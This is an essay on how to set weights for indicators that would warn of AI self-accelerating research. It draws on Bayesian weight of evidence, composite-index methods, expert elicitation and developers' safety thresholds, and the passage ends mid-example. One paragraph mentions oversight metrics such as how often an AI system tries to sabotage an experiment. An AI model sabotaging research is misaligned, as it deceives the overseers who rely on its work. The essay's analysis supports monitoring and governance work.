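# Setting weights for AI acceleration indicators without past intelligence explosions

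## AI self-acceleration and the missing past cases

AI research automation is the use of AI systems for parts of AI development, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Self-acceleration occurs when this automation makes AI progress faster. An intelligence explosion is self-acceleration that compounds until years of progress take months or less. AI companies already use research automation every day, but nobody has documented an intelligence explosion. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems without people) "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Self-acceleration lies between research automation and an intelligence explosion, and is much harder to recognise than either.

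Governments and AI companies want early warning of AI self-acceleration, because laws, safeguards and institutions take years to build and would not speed up along with the technology. No single measurement would give that warning reliably, so a warning system has to combine several, and someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Economists who try to predict banking crises can derive these weights from past crises, and epidemiologists can derive them from past outbreaks. AI self-acceleration has no agreed past episode, so the weights need some other justification.

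### Why automation can rise without faster progress

The case for expecting an explosion rests on a comparison of two growth rates, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out. Better AI software (new architectures, training methods, data and tools around the model) gets more out of the same chips, but each further improvement tends to need more research effort because researchers find the easy ones first. If AI systems supply that effort and the software improves faster than the required effort grows, each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. If the software improves more slowly than that, each round takes longer and the feedback loop fades.

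Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is the midpoint between roughly eight months for the efficiency of training models and roughly four for the efficiency of running them. Forethought judges that efficiency is probably growing faster than research effort, which it approximates by the number of human researchers. But these growth rates come from years in which people did nearly all of the research, so the estimate has to be extrapolated to a period when AI does most of it, which nobody has observed.

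The limited supply of chips is the main reason to doubt a software-driven intelligence explosion. A fixed stock limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months, however quickly someone had the idea for it. Forethought answers that efficiency gains also reduce the computing power and time needed for experiments and training runs. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Forethought's Tom Davidson nevertheless called limited computing power "the strongest objection" to such an explosion. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argued there that automating the research effort alone would not bring enormous gains.

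The share of a project's human work that AI systems take over can differ from how much they speed up the project. A hypothetical project takes ten weeks, with four weeks of people writing code and studying results and six weeks of waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed allotment of chips. If AI systems did all of the human work instantly, the project would take six weeks and run about 1.7 times as fast. If they did half of the human work instantly, it would take eight weeks and run 1.25 times as fast.

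*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems might do nearly every task in AI research while one human activity, such as setting the overall research direction, holds up everything else. Measured automation would then be high, but progress would continue at its old pace. Once AI systems took over that last activity, progress could speed up dramatically while measured automation barely rose. This makes a fixed weight for automation hard to justify, because the same small rise could accompany either almost no change in the pace of progress or a dramatic one.

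Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. A company may buy more chips or hire more researchers, or someone may have an unusually good idea. Self-acceleration is the claim that automation is causing the speedup, so neither high automation nor fast progress establishes it, and even both together leave some doubt.

### Indicators, weights and triggers

An indicator is a measured quantity that someone expects to change when self-acceleration begins. A composite is a single score that combines several indicators, and a weight is how much an indicator counts in that score. A threshold is a value set in advance, and a trigger is the rule that calls for a response, such as tighter security or a report to a regulator, when a reading passes it.

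Suppose a regulator tracks three indicators and records how far each is above its usual level, in units of its usual variation. One quarter, progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) is at 2, the speed-up that researchers report is at 1, and the share of chips running AI agents inside the company is at 0. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a composite of 1.3, which is below the trigger threshold of 1.5. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.6, which is above it. The first set of weights produces a miss if self-acceleration has begun, and the second produces a false alarm if it has not.

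Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that could serve as indicators, in four groups: experimental, survey-based, operational and organizational. Four of the metrics concern only human oversight of AI research, such as how often an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment. The other ten relate to automation or the pace of progress.

| Group | Metrics | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tasks; AI systems compared with people and with mixed teams on such tasks; computing power needed to reach a given score | Much of it: companies publish scores, and outsiders can run tests and estimate efficiency |
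| Survey-based | Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up; AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | What companies choose to release |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Nothing, unless a company reports it |
| Organizational | Number of researchers; division of computing power between uses; computing power as a share of research spending; actions that AI systems may take without approval | Rough estimates of headcount and of the division of computing power |

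Chan and colleagues class the two kinds of test on research tasks as leading indicators, meaning they change before the event. An AI system has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. But a score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is, because real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than a benchmark. Models also reach the top of a benchmark quickly, and it then stops being useful as an indicator.

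Many of the other metrics lag. Researchers' time, headcount and the capital share (spending on computing power as a share of all research spending) show automation only after it has happened, so the best moment to intervene may have passed by the time they look alarming. Permission lists are harder to classify, since a company could let its AI systems launch training runs some time before any of them did. The computing power needed for a given score tracks progress itself, so it would show an acceleration once one was under way, but not the cause, which could be better algorithms, better data or larger training runs.

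So the early, public indicators are only loosely related to the event, and most of the more closely related ones appear late and are internal to companies. For some indicators, it is even uncertain whether a rise or a fall would signal acceleration. Chan and colleagues list a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation, but warn that the number could stay high or even rise until automation is complete, because AI tools make each remaining researcher more valuable. Anyone setting a weight for headcount today would have to guess whether it should be positive or negative.

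The most informative company data are often the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate the division of computing power and the role of AI in major decisions as clearly high in sensitivity. They rate staff surveys as low, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published results from one. But researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work may not match their output. Companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention.

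OpenAI has published figures for how its models have improved in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. The figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning in steps.

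### How past cases would fix the weights

With dozens of past episodes the procedure is routine. An analyst who wants warning of banking crises collects quarterly readings of credit growth, house prices and the like for many countries. She marks each quarter 1 if a crisis followed within, say, two years, and 0 if none did. Then she fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

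log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a crisis, the x's are the indicator readings and the b's are their weights. She fits the weights to make p high for the quarters marked 1 and low for those marked 0. She then tests the result on crises she left out of the fit, and sets a threshold that balances the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed crises.

For AI, at least some of the indicator readings exist, but every quarter is marked 0 because there has been no intelligence explosion. The model can then fit the data as closely as anyone likes, whatever the values of b₁ and b₂, by making b₀ so negative that p is close to zero in every quarter. The data therefore provide no basis for choosing one set of weights over another, and ten more years of quarters marked 0 would not change this.

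Data from quarters without self-acceleration show how much each indicator normally fluctuates, which indicators move together, and how often a trigger would have produced a false alarm. But an indicator's weight should depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading when self-acceleration is under way divided by the probability of the same reading when it is not. These data cannot be used to estimate the first probability.

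All this takes for granted that every past quarter deserves its 0, which depends on what counts as the event.

### Rival definitions of the event

Three leading developers have each defined a level of AI research automation at which they would call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds are the nearest thing to official definitions of self-acceleration. The texts compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), which contains the thresholds for Google DeepMind's models; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025). The terms of OpenAI's highest self-improvement level, "Critical", appear in a post that criticizes it, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*.

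| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Models can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Speed of progress | Double | "Substantially accelerating", with no number | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time |
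| Compared with | The rate it would expect, and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help | Historical rates | 2024 |
| Duration | Observed or expected; no minimum for the doubling | Not stated | Several months |

Anthropic and OpenAI each treat their level as reached if either the automation condition or the speed condition holds, while Google makes the two conditions separate levels. None of the three uses a weighted composite. An either-or rule avoids the need to set weights, but under it the level is not reached even when there is strong evidence just short of both thresholds.

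Anthropic gives the most exact account of speed. Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale, so a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic separates this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress. The baseline is the fastest earlier rate measured over at least three model generations, which keeps one lucky release from setting it. Automation must also be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling, in a way that makes even greater acceleration look likely. Whether Anthropic has already crossed this threshold depends on measurements from inside the company.

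Suppose progress runs at 2.5 times its earlier rate for a year, and everyone agrees that automation is the reason and that the trend will continue. The event has happened by Anthropic's definition, but progress would have to double again to meet OpenAI's speed condition. Google would have to decide whether 2.5 is substantial. The analyst would mark the same four quarters 1 under one definition and 0 under another, and any weights fitted to them would differ. A company could also meet an automation condition without meeting the speed condition. If chips are the bottleneck, as in the ten-week project above, it could replace its whole research staff with AI systems and still fall far short of a fivefold speedup.

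The post against OpenAI's threshold makes a more basic complaint, that nobody could measure it. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement precisely enough for an evaluator to apply, give a way to compare one release with another, or specify how long "several months" is. A version of the post titled *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* adds that both of OpenAI's conditions come too late, because a company that already has a superhuman AI researcher has little time left to prepare. It proposes instead a halt once a model's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon, published by the AI testing non-profit METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This threshold would be easier to check, but it measures capability rather than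 acceleration, and steady progress at the old rate would eventually reach it.

The definitions also change. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration. Chan and colleagues quote an early 2026 version that defined acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. By July, Anthropic had replaced that fixed period with the present baseline. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update when it applied the cybersecurity threshold to a new model. An expert could reasonably give different weights for different versions of the same event.

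Even with an agreed definition, outsiders would be short of data. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that several leading AI companies say AI systems write most of their new code, while no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The paper found no systematic reporting from leading AI companies or hardware vendors on the share of research that AI systems carry out, the computing power used for experiments that AI systems direct, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. The lack of reporting on ideas is probably the most serious gap for a warning system. Without such figures, an outsider who saw the pace of progress double could not easily tell whether the cause was self-acceleration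 or unusually large chip purchases that year.

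## What a weight measures and how much the choice matters

Suppose a regulator has settled on one definition of self-acceleration, and companies send it all the data it asks for. It still has to decide how much each reading should change its beliefs, which can be calculated exactly using probability theory.

### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, worked with Alan Turing to break ciphers during the Second World War. The codebreakers needed a running score for how strongly the clues so far favoured a guess. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the general form of that score.

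Write H for the hypothesis that self-acceleration is under way, E for an indicator reading, and P(E | H) for the probability of the reading if H is true. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' theorem then takes this form:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the weight of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

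log-odds after E = log-odds before E + weight of evidence of E

Now add a second reading, F. The probability of seeing both if H is true is P(E | H) × P(F | E and H), and the same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives:

weight of E and F together = weight of E + weight of F once E is known

This always holds, but it is awkward to use because the weight of F depends on what else the regulator has seen. The sum becomes simple if F is independent of E both when H is true and when H is false. Knowing E then doesn't change the weight of F, and each indicator contributes a fixed amount. Good states both conditions in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, and both matter. Two indicators satisfy them if they rise together only because self-acceleration pushes both up, but not if they also rise together in ordinary quarters.

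Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, a ratio of 4 is about 6, and a ratio of 10 is exactly 10. Good describes one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, as roughly the smallest difference in evidence that human judgement can detect.

Suppose a regulator starts with a 5 percent probability of self-acceleration and watches two indicators. This quarter's benchmark results are four times as probable with self-acceleration as without it, and the speed-up researchers report in a staff survey is three times as probable.

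| Step | Odds | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (5 percent) | 1 to 19 | −12.8 |
| Benchmark results, ratio 4 | 4 to 19 | +6.0 |
| Staff survey, ratio 3 | 12 to 19 | +4.8 |
| Result (39 percent) | 12 to 19 | −2.0 |

But if the researchers had looked at the published benchmark scores before answering the survey, their answers would only repeat those scores, and the odds would stop at 4 to 19, a probability of 17 percent. The readings and each indicator's own ratio are the same in both cases, so the difference between 39 and 17 percent comes entirely from the assumption about overlap.

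The weights in a composite look different from this because they multiply readings rather than add logarithms, but the two coincide in a simple case. In ordinary quarters, the indicator follows a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation) of 1. During self-acceleration, it follows the same curve centered on a higher value, d. With natural logarithms, the weight of evidence of a reading x is then d·x − d²/2. This formula multiplies the reading by d, so the right weight for the indicator is d, the distance that self-acceleration would move it, measured in standard deviations.

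### What ordinary quarters can supply

Quarters without self-acceleration can supply only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, P(E | not H). If 3 of 30 such quarters had a reading at least this high, the denominator is about 10 percent. The same limit applies to the composite weight d, which is a distance measured in units of the usual variation. Past data give the usual variation but not the distance.

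Past data still limit how strongly a reading can favor self-acceleration. If the estimated probability of the reading without self-acceleration is 10 percent, the likelihood ratio is at most 10, even if self-acceleration would be certain to produce the reading. An indicator that has often been this high without self-acceleration therefore cannot be strong evidence for it. Past data do not set a corresponding minimum. If the probability of the reading under self-acceleration is below 10 percent, the ratio falls below 1 and the reading is evidence against self-acceleration.

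Past data can also expose inconsistent guesses. Turing noticed that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. Good illustrates this with a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average multiplier is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1.

The same calculation works for an AI indicator. Suppose its readings were high in 10 percent of past quarters, middling in 60 percent and low in 30 percent, and an expert gives these readings ratios of 4, 1 and 0.5. The average over ordinary quarters is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.15, or 1.15, when it should be 1, so the three ratios cannot all be right. Lowering the middle ratio to 0.75 would correct the average. The expert may not have realised that if she treats a high reading as strong evidence, she must treat a middling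 or low reading as some evidence against. But many other sets of ratios also average 1, including one in which every ratio is 1 and the indicator is worthless.

Weights are also hard to set because "self-acceleration is under way" covers several situations. A company might release its improved models quickly (open acceleration), and public benchmark scores would jump. Or it might keep them for internal research (hidden acceleration), and public scores would hardly move. Good shows that the likelihood ratio for a hypothesis with several versions is the average of the versions' ratios, weighted by how probable each version is if the hypothesis is true. If a jump in public scores has a ratio of 6 for open acceleration and 0.5 for hidden acceleration, and the two are equally likely, the overall ratio is 3.25. If hidden acceleration is four times as likely as open, the ratio drops to 1.6. The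 weight for benchmarks therefore depends partly on a forecast of whether companies will release their improved models quickly.

Adding weights can also give the wrong total when acceleration could take several forms. Suppose two public benchmarks each have a ratio of 6 for open acceleration and 0.5 for hidden acceleration, the two forms are equally likely, and the benchmarks are independent within each form and in ordinary quarters. Adding their weights is equivalent to multiplying their overall ratios, which gives 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10.6. The correct figure is the average of 36 and 0.25, or about 18, because a jump in one benchmark makes open acceleration more likely, which makes a jump in the other stronger evidence. If an internal measure with a ratio of 0.5 for open acceleration and 6 for hidden acceleration replaces one benchmark, multiplication still gives 10.6, but the correct figure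 is 3. Adding weights can therefore understate or overstate the evidence, and past quarters don't reveal which.

Overlap in ordinary quarters is easier to handle, at least in theory. Past data show how strongly two indicators correlate. If that correlation r stays the same during the event, and self-acceleration would raise the indicators by d₁ and d₂, the right weight for the first is (d₁ − r·d₂) / (1 − r²), with the subscripts swapped for the second. Suppose r is 0.8, d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 1. The weights are then about 3.3 and −1.7. The second indicator gets a negative weight even though self-acceleration would raise it, because it mostly picks up fluctuations that also affect the first, and subtracting it removes them. If d₂ is 1.8 instead, the second weight becomes positive. Nobody currently knows whether 1 or 1.8 is closer to the truth, so in this example even the sign of the second weight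 is a guess.

Even with correct weights, the result would still depend a good deal on luck. Turing worked out how much the total weight of evidence varies when it follows a bell curve. In Good's example, the evidence yields an average of 16 decibans when the hypothesis is true, a likelihood ratio of 40. One time in six it yields less than 4 decibans, a ratio of only 2.5. The average result would raise the regulator's probability from 5 percent to 68 percent, while one of these unlucky results would leave it below 12 percent.

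### From a probability to a response

A probability of 39 percent does not settle whether to act. As Good remarks, the right action depends on utilities as well, meaning how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, such as tighter security and slower research for no reason, and M the extra harm from a miss. If the probability of self-acceleration is p, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

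respond when p is greater than A / (A + M)

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is 1/3. The regulator should then respond at 39 percent but not at 17 percent, so the decision depends on whether the staff survey repeats the benchmarks. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent and the regulator should respond in both cases. The overlap changes the decision only if a miss is between about 1.6 and 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the regulator should not respond in either case, and above it the regulator should respond in both.

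The ratio of the two harms may therefore matter more than the precise weights. Someone who thinks a missed intelligence explosion would be a hundred times worse than a false alarm would respond at a probability of 1 percent, which is below the regulator's starting point, and so would need no indicators. This favors responses that do little harm if the alarm is false. A trigger that only requires a company to report more data has a small A, so rough weights and a low threshold are acceptable, but a trigger that halts a training run has a large A and needs better weights.

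The starting probability is also a judgement. If it is 1 percent instead of 5, the same two independent indicators raise it to 11 percent, and if it is 20 percent, they raise it to 75. Good describes the same problem in criminal trials, where the initial probability of guilt is far smaller if the accused is treated as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place. A regulator faces a similar choice of reference class, because AI in 2026 could be treated as one more technology or as the first one able to do research.

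### Weights that need no outcomes

Statisticians who build indexes of national well-being or corruption also lack an outcome to fit weights to. Kovacic's *Weighting methods*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts their solutions into equal weights, statistical weights and weights based on opinion. Experts may supply opinion-based weights by dividing a budget of points among the indicators or by comparing indicators in pairs.

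Equal weights are the most common choice, used in both the Human Development Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index. They are easy to explain, and they suit cases where nobody knows which indicator matters most or where the interested parties cannot agree. But equal weights don't give indicators equal influence. The European Skills Index weights its three parts equally, yet the score correlates at about 0.8 with two of them and at only 0.64 with the third, which tends to vary independently of the other two. Equal weights also give more total weight to whichever kind of indicator is most numerous. A regulator who combines three benchmarks and one internal measure with equal weights has given benchmarks 75 percent of the composite, perhaps only because benchmarks are easy to obtain.

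Principal component analysis derives weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most, which is in effect the pattern most of them share, and weights each indicator by how closely it follows that pattern. Kovacic warns that this "punishes" indicators that correlate poorly with the rest, even if they are conceptually important. Applied to the European Skills Index, it cut the weight of the independent third part from 0.33 to 0.23.

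Principal component analysis gives more weight to indicators that move together, which is close to the opposite of what weight of evidence requires in a warning system. Suppose the three benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.8, and the internal measure, say the share of experiments that AI systems design, correlates with each of them at 0.2. The method then gives each benchmark a weight of about 0.30 and the internal measure 0.11. Yet the benchmarks largely repeat each other, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them, while the internal measure adds mostly new information. The indicators' agreement in ordinary quarters may also have nothing to do with how they would behave during an intelligence explosion.

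"Benefit of the doubt" weights come from data envelopment analysis, which Kovacic also lists. In an index of countries, each country gets the weights that give it the highest score, provided that no country would score above 1 under those same weights. This is meant to prevent complaints about unfair weighting. A regulator could apply the method to quarters instead of countries, giving each quarter the weights that produce its highest, most alarming score. But any quarter that set a record on a single indicator could then score 1, because all the weight could go on that indicator. Many AI indicators rise steadily, so nearly every quarter would set a record and score 1. The weights would also change from one quarter to the next, making it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from the readings or the weights.

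None of these methods uses P(E | H). They can summarise a set of indicators, prevent disputes or describe how the indicators moved in the past, but an indicator could do well by all three standards and still be useless as a warning.

### How little equal weights lose

There is a credible argument that the choice of weights hardly matters. Psychologists found in the 1970s that crude weights often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of combining the same information. The figures are correlations with the outcome, so 1 would be perfect prediction. For the random weights, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets for each problem, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative.

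| What was to be predicted | People's own judgement | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

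Equal weights beat human judgement in every study, and they beat fitted weights in all but the psychiatric study. That study had 861 patients for 11 test scores, while the study of grades had only 90 students for 10 variables. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per indicator to outperform equal weights. So even after a few episodes of self-acceleration, weights fitted to them might well do worse than equal weights.

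Dawes also considers a case much like AI's, where nobody can measure the outcome. Admissions committees want to select students who will flourish professionally, but there is no good definition of flourishing, and waiting for the results would take at least 20 years. He suggests that committees can still pick variables that probably correlate positively with it and add them up. He thinks people are good at choosing which variables to consider but bad at combining them.

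Using equal weights instead of the true ones can lose only a modest share of the variation in an outcome. Suppose k uncorrelated indicators each have a standard deviation of 1, and their true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing all the weights with 0.5 then has an expected loss of k/48 of the variation, or about 6 percent for three indicators. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), Wainer calculated a loss of less than k/96, or about 3 percent, because he added up the squared errors over the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 without dividing by its width. Laughlin published the correction in 1978.

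Rozeboom (1979) made a more damaging criticism in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*. If the indicators are uncorrelated, their squared true weights sum to the share of the outcome's variation they explain, which cannot exceed 1. Weights that average 0.5 each use up at least a quarter on average, so the theorem can apply to three indicators at most. Rozeboom called its relevance to practical prediction "demonstrably almost nil". He agreed that equal weights often come close to the best ones, but showed that how close they come depends on how uneven the best weights are and how the indicators correlate.

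His formulas apply easily to two composites of the same three indicators, one with equal weights and the other with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The composites correlate at 0.99 if every pair of indicators correlates at 0.8, at 0.85 if the indicators are uncorrelated, and at 0.67 if every pair correlates at −0.3.

The average correlation between indicators can also understate how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose three benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.8, three internal measures do the same, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.32. If only the internal measures deserve any weight, an equal-weight composite of all six correlates with the right composite at only 0.71. Rozeboom's approximation gives about 0.89 for weights this uneven but chosen without regard to the groups. Such a divide between public and internal indicators is quite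 plausible for AI.

Dawes and Wainer both require the analyst to know which way each indicator points. Wainer would discard any indicator whose direction is in doubt, which for AI would rule out the number of researchers at a company. The indicators must also be in comparable units, which is hard to achieve for a measure with only a few quarters of history. If its usual variation is estimated at 0.1 but is really 0.3, dividing by the estimate triples the indicator's influence, whatever its official weight.

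Correlation may also be the wrong yardstick. Critics objected to Dawes that it ignores the consequences of wrong classifications. He replied that most social decisions are comparative, and that a university choosing the best of its applicants only needs a good ranking. This is a fair answer for admissions but not for an alarm, because a regulator has to decide whether the current quarter passes a threshold, not which of thirty quarters is the most alarming.

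Thresholds magnify small differences between composites. Suppose readings follow a bell curve, and each of two composites triggers a response in its highest 5 percent of quarters. If their correlation is 0.986, then when one triggers a response, the other does too about 86 percent of the time. That share falls to about 56 percent if their correlation is 0.85.

Moreover, all these correlations describe ordinary quarters. If self-acceleration added 3 units to just one of the three indicators that correlate at 0.8, the equal-weight composite would rise by 1.1 times its usual variation. The uneven composite would rise by 1.9 times its own usual variation if that indicator had the weight of 0.6, but by only 0.3 times if it had the weight of 0.1. The two composites would then disagree in the one quarter that mattered, after being practically interchangeable for years. Researchers in the studies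 that Dawes reviewed could test their weights against known outcomes, so a failure of this kind would have shown up in their results, but for AI it would stay hidden until self-acceleration happened.

### Varying the weights

When nobody can defend any one set of weights, an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which means trying many sets and seeing how often the conclusion changes. Kovacic gives an example from the Social Progress Index, which ranks countries. Switching from equal weights to principal component weights moved countries by an average of 4.49 places in the environmental quality component, but by only 0.51 places in the index as a whole. Kovacic adds that producing similar rankings does not make two weighting schemes equivalent.

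The same exercise works for a trigger. In the previous section's example, the readings were 2 for benchmark progress, 1 for the reported speed-up and 0 for the share of chips running AI agents, and the threshold was 1.5. Two sets of weights led to opposite decisions on these readings. Of all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1, exactly one in eight puts the composite above the threshold.

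If the regulator's advisers agree on nothing else, they may at least agree that benchmarks deserve the most weight and chips the least. That seems like progress, but of the sets that respect this order, exactly half trigger a response and half do not. The advisers could agree on the ranking of all three indicators and still have no better guide to action than a coin. (Both fractions treat every set of weights as equally plausible, which is a judgement in its own right.)

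The choice of weights can change the decision only when some indicators are above the threshold and others are below it, because a composite with non-negative weights that add up to 1 always lies between its lowest and highest readings. With readings of 2, 1.8 and 1.6, every set of weights would trigger a response, and with readings of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, none would. Early in a self-acceleration, indicators are likely to fall on both sides of the threshold, since some lead and others lag.

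## Methods for obtaining weights from experts

Trying many sets of weights shows how much the results depend on the weights, but not which set to use. People who study AI research may have some idea of how the indicators would behave during self-acceleration, and decision analysts have developed several procedures for turning such ideas into numbers. In most of these procedures, however, experts judge how important an indicator is, which is different from how good a warning it gives.

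### Asking how important each indicator is

Budget allocation is the simplest procedure. Each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the analyst averages the answers, sometimes after further rounds in which the experts move closer to agreement. In *Step 5*, another set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, d'Hombres (2019) considers the method suitable for up to eight or ten indicators. She advises analysts to recruit experts with varied backgrounds and show them the indicators in random order.

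The choice of experts can affect the weights substantially. The Multidimensional Poverty Assessment Tool used points from 42 experts in ten countries. Their average weights were close to equal for four of its components, but the experts from China disagreed strongly with the others on ten subcomponents. The people who build the index also keep some influence over the weights. For the Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor, three groups of experts gave "creative economy" an average of 35 points, but its final weight was 40.

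In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, experts compare indicators two at a time instead of assigning points. They say which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). The table adapts d'Hombres's worked example by substituting AI indicators. Each number is how many times as important the row indicator is as the column indicator.

| | Benchmark progress | Reported speed-up | Chips running AI agents |
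|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress | 1 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Reported speed-up | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Chips running AI agents | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1 |

The weights, or "priority vector", are the principal eigenvector of this matrix. A simple approximation is to divide each number by its column total and then average across each row. This gives weights of 0.28 for benchmark progress, 0.64 for the reported speed-up and 0.07 for the chips.

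The expert in this example contradicts herself. If the reported speed-up is three times as important as benchmark progress, and benchmark progress is five times as important as the chips, then the reported speed-up should be 15 times as important as the chips. She put it at 7, and the scale would not have let her go above 9. Saaty's check starts from the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, λ, which equals the number of indicators n if the answers agree perfectly and is higher otherwise:

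consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

The consistency ratio is the consistency index divided by the average index of randomly filled matrices. Here λ is about 3.065, so the index is 0.032. Random matrices of this size average about 0.58, so the ratio is 0.06, below Saaty's suggested limit of 0.1.

Experts' comparisons are often inconsistent. When scientists at the Joint Research Centre compared the eight indicators of the Technological Achievement Index, their consistency ratios ranged from 0.011 to 0.455. One scientist rated technology exports far above each of the other seven indicators, while another rated internet hosts highest. Even a perfect ratio of 0 shows only that an expert's judgments are consistent with each other.

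Swing weighting takes more account of how far each indicator can move. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* describes the steps. The expert imagines every criterion at its worst level and picks the one whose move to its best level would improve matters most. That criterion gets 100 points, and the others get fewer points the less valuable their moves are. Dividing each score by the total turns scores of 100, 60 and 40 into weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For an alarm, the expert would start with every indicator at its ordinary level and ask which rise would worry her most. An indicator already near its maximum would get few points because it has little room to rise.

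The healthcare review also counts the answers each method needs from an expert. Ten indicators require 10 answers if experts assign weights directly, 18 if they use swing weighting to rank and then score the indicators, and 45 if they compare every pair, as in the analytic hierarchy process. The review rates the risk of bias as high for direct weighting, moderate to high for swing weighting, moderate for the analytic hierarchy process, and low for choice experiments, in which people choose between whole scenarios and a statistical model infers the weights. But choice experiments usually need hundreds of respondents, and there may not be that many people who know enough about the inside of AI companies.

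An expert who can't defend exact weights might still be willing to rank the indicators. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) surveys formulas that turn a ranking into weights. For three indicators, the rank sum method assigns 3, 2 and 1 points, so the weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The rank order centroid method averages all sets of weights that fit the ranking, which gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

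In the earlier example with readings of 2, 1 and 0 and a threshold of 1.5, the rank sum composite is 1.33, so there is no alarm. The centroid composite is exactly 1.5, which triggers an alarm only if reaching the threshold is enough. Danielson reports that the centroid beat rank sum and equal weights in early simulations, and that researchers have since proposed better formulas. Because researchers know the true weights in such simulations, they can measure how well a formula recovers an expert's preferences, but they can't tell whether those preferences make a good alarm.

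### Why importance is not warning value

In a hypothetical example, an expert gives the share of code written by AI 40 points out of 100, and gives research speed at fixed compute (how fast researchers improve models when their supply of chips stays the same) only 10. The analyst then asks how probable a high reading of each would be with and without self-acceleration.

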